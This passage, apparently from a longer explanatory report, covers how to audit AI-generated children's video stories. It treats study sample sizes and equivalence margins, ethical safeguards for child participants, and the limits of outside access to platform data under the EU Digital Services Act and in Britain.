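If a child's answers to different questions correlate at 0.3, asking five questions instead of one reduces the number of children needed in each group by 199. Asking ten instead of five reduces it by only 25 more and doubles the length of the test, so five questions are probably enough for a four-year-old.

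Some of the tests need more than 712 children. The toys test compares how much damage toys do with each copy, and detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects takes about four times as many children in total. Small groups are also a problem. If a tenth of the 712 children have a disability, there will be about 36 of them for each copy. With one question per child, the team could reliably detect a rise from 60 per cent only if it reached nearly 90.

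A small study also can't show that two versions are equally good. Suppose the team tests 40 children on each version and 24 in each group answer correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference still runs from 21 points worse to 21 points better. A study of this size would miss a real fall from 60 to 50 per cent about 85 per cent of the time.

The toy-monster experiment has the same limitation. Even if all the children's answers were independent, the results would be compatible with moving backgrounds lowering their performance by as much as 17 points or raising it by as much as 5.

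To show that the latest copy is no more than 10 points worse, the team would need about 377 children per copy, each answering one question, assuming the true rate of correct answers is 60 per cent after both copies. For a margin of 5 points, it would need about 1,507 per copy. The team should therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", so that a company can't pass by running a study too small to detect a decline.

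### Safeguards for the children

Measuring the programmes first also protects children, because the team can withhold any story that exceeds the ceilings. An ethics board should approve the rest of the audit. Parents should give written consent after the team explains, in plain words, that some versions may hold attention better than they teach.

The tester should also seek the child's own agreement, called assent. She can ask, "Would you like to watch a story and play a game?" and should ask again before each part. Ten minutes of viewing is enough for a toddler and 20 for an older child, with one session a day. The session ends if the child asks to stop, cries or keeps turning away, and nobody coaxes the child to continue. The family receives the same payment whether or not the child finishes.

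Parents who wear blindfolds, as in the toy-monster experiment, can't influence the results, but they also can't see when their child is distressed. A second adult should therefore watch the child and have the authority to end the session. Scrambled stories can upset children, so the team should offer the proper version once its measurements are complete. Someone outside the team should review the first 20 sessions and pause the audit if more than two children became distressed. The team should delete video of children's faces once it has coded their behaviour.

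### What outsiders can check in 2026

No published audit of a children's generator follows this sequence. The closest official checks are the yearly risk assessments and independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. An auditor can reject a company's reasoning, as one did in rating Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir point out that these documents don't address whether companies keep users safe.

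Other outsiders study what a platform shows them. In *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*, Mostafavi reports that University of Michigan researchers imitated children's YouTube searches and collected 2,880 recommended thumbnails, many of them with violent or frightening clickbait. In *Slop for Kids*, Goes Mintz and Bozzi (2026) found that most of the AI-made children's videos they studied had drawn few views. They also had trouble deciding what counted as AI-made, since many producers use AI for only part of the work. Labels are an unreliable guide because, as Lajka found, creators don't consistently disclose realistic AI images.

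Rating schemes cover only a small part of the first test. Common Sense Media's *Attention Capture*, developed with the Berkeley laboratory where Shepherd worked, sorts YouTube videos into four levels of flicker. An episode of *Bluey* scores 45,017, and a video from a popular children's channel scores 430,858. The scheme advises avoiding the highest level for children up to two and allowing it only occasionally from three to five. It does not account for sound or content, and its published description gives no cut-off scores for the levels. It also presents the link between high scores and weaker self-control as more certain than the experiments on pace and fantasy justify. The American television ratings, which TV Parental Guidelines (2026) says streaming services should apply consistently, inform parents about a programme's content.

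Researchers can also ask very large platforms for data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The platforms decide on requests for public data, and some take much longer than others. In a small, unrepresentative set of researchers' experiences that Klinger describes, X took 69 days on average and YouTube took 13, though only three cases concerned YouTube. National regulators decide on requests for non-public data, such as what young people have seen in their feeds. The European Commission reported that the regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk.

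One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected in February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different users, and these would be the nearest equivalent to comparing training rounds. But Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, so it wouldn't help anybody audit a small story app.

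British researchers have no better access. A taskforce concluded in September 2026 that they still face significant barriers to the data they need to study children's wellbeing (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Even the children's media industry has trouble measuring its audience. Horgan (2026), in *When Metrics Fall Short*, writes that most video platforms reveal little about viewing by children under 13, and that panels of volunteer households become too small once researchers divide them by age and platform. A coalition of companies that wants more measurement commissioned her report, but academic researchers describe the same problem.

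Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can't see what a children's generator is rewarded for, obtain its earlier versions, or learn which changes the company tried and dropped. They can buy the app, request the same 50 stories every month while playing the same recording to the camera, and save the results. If flicker or noise rose steadily, they would have good reason to ask why, although the company might only have changed its animation software. They could also show the saved stories to children for the other tests, but a saved story no longer responds to the child watching it.
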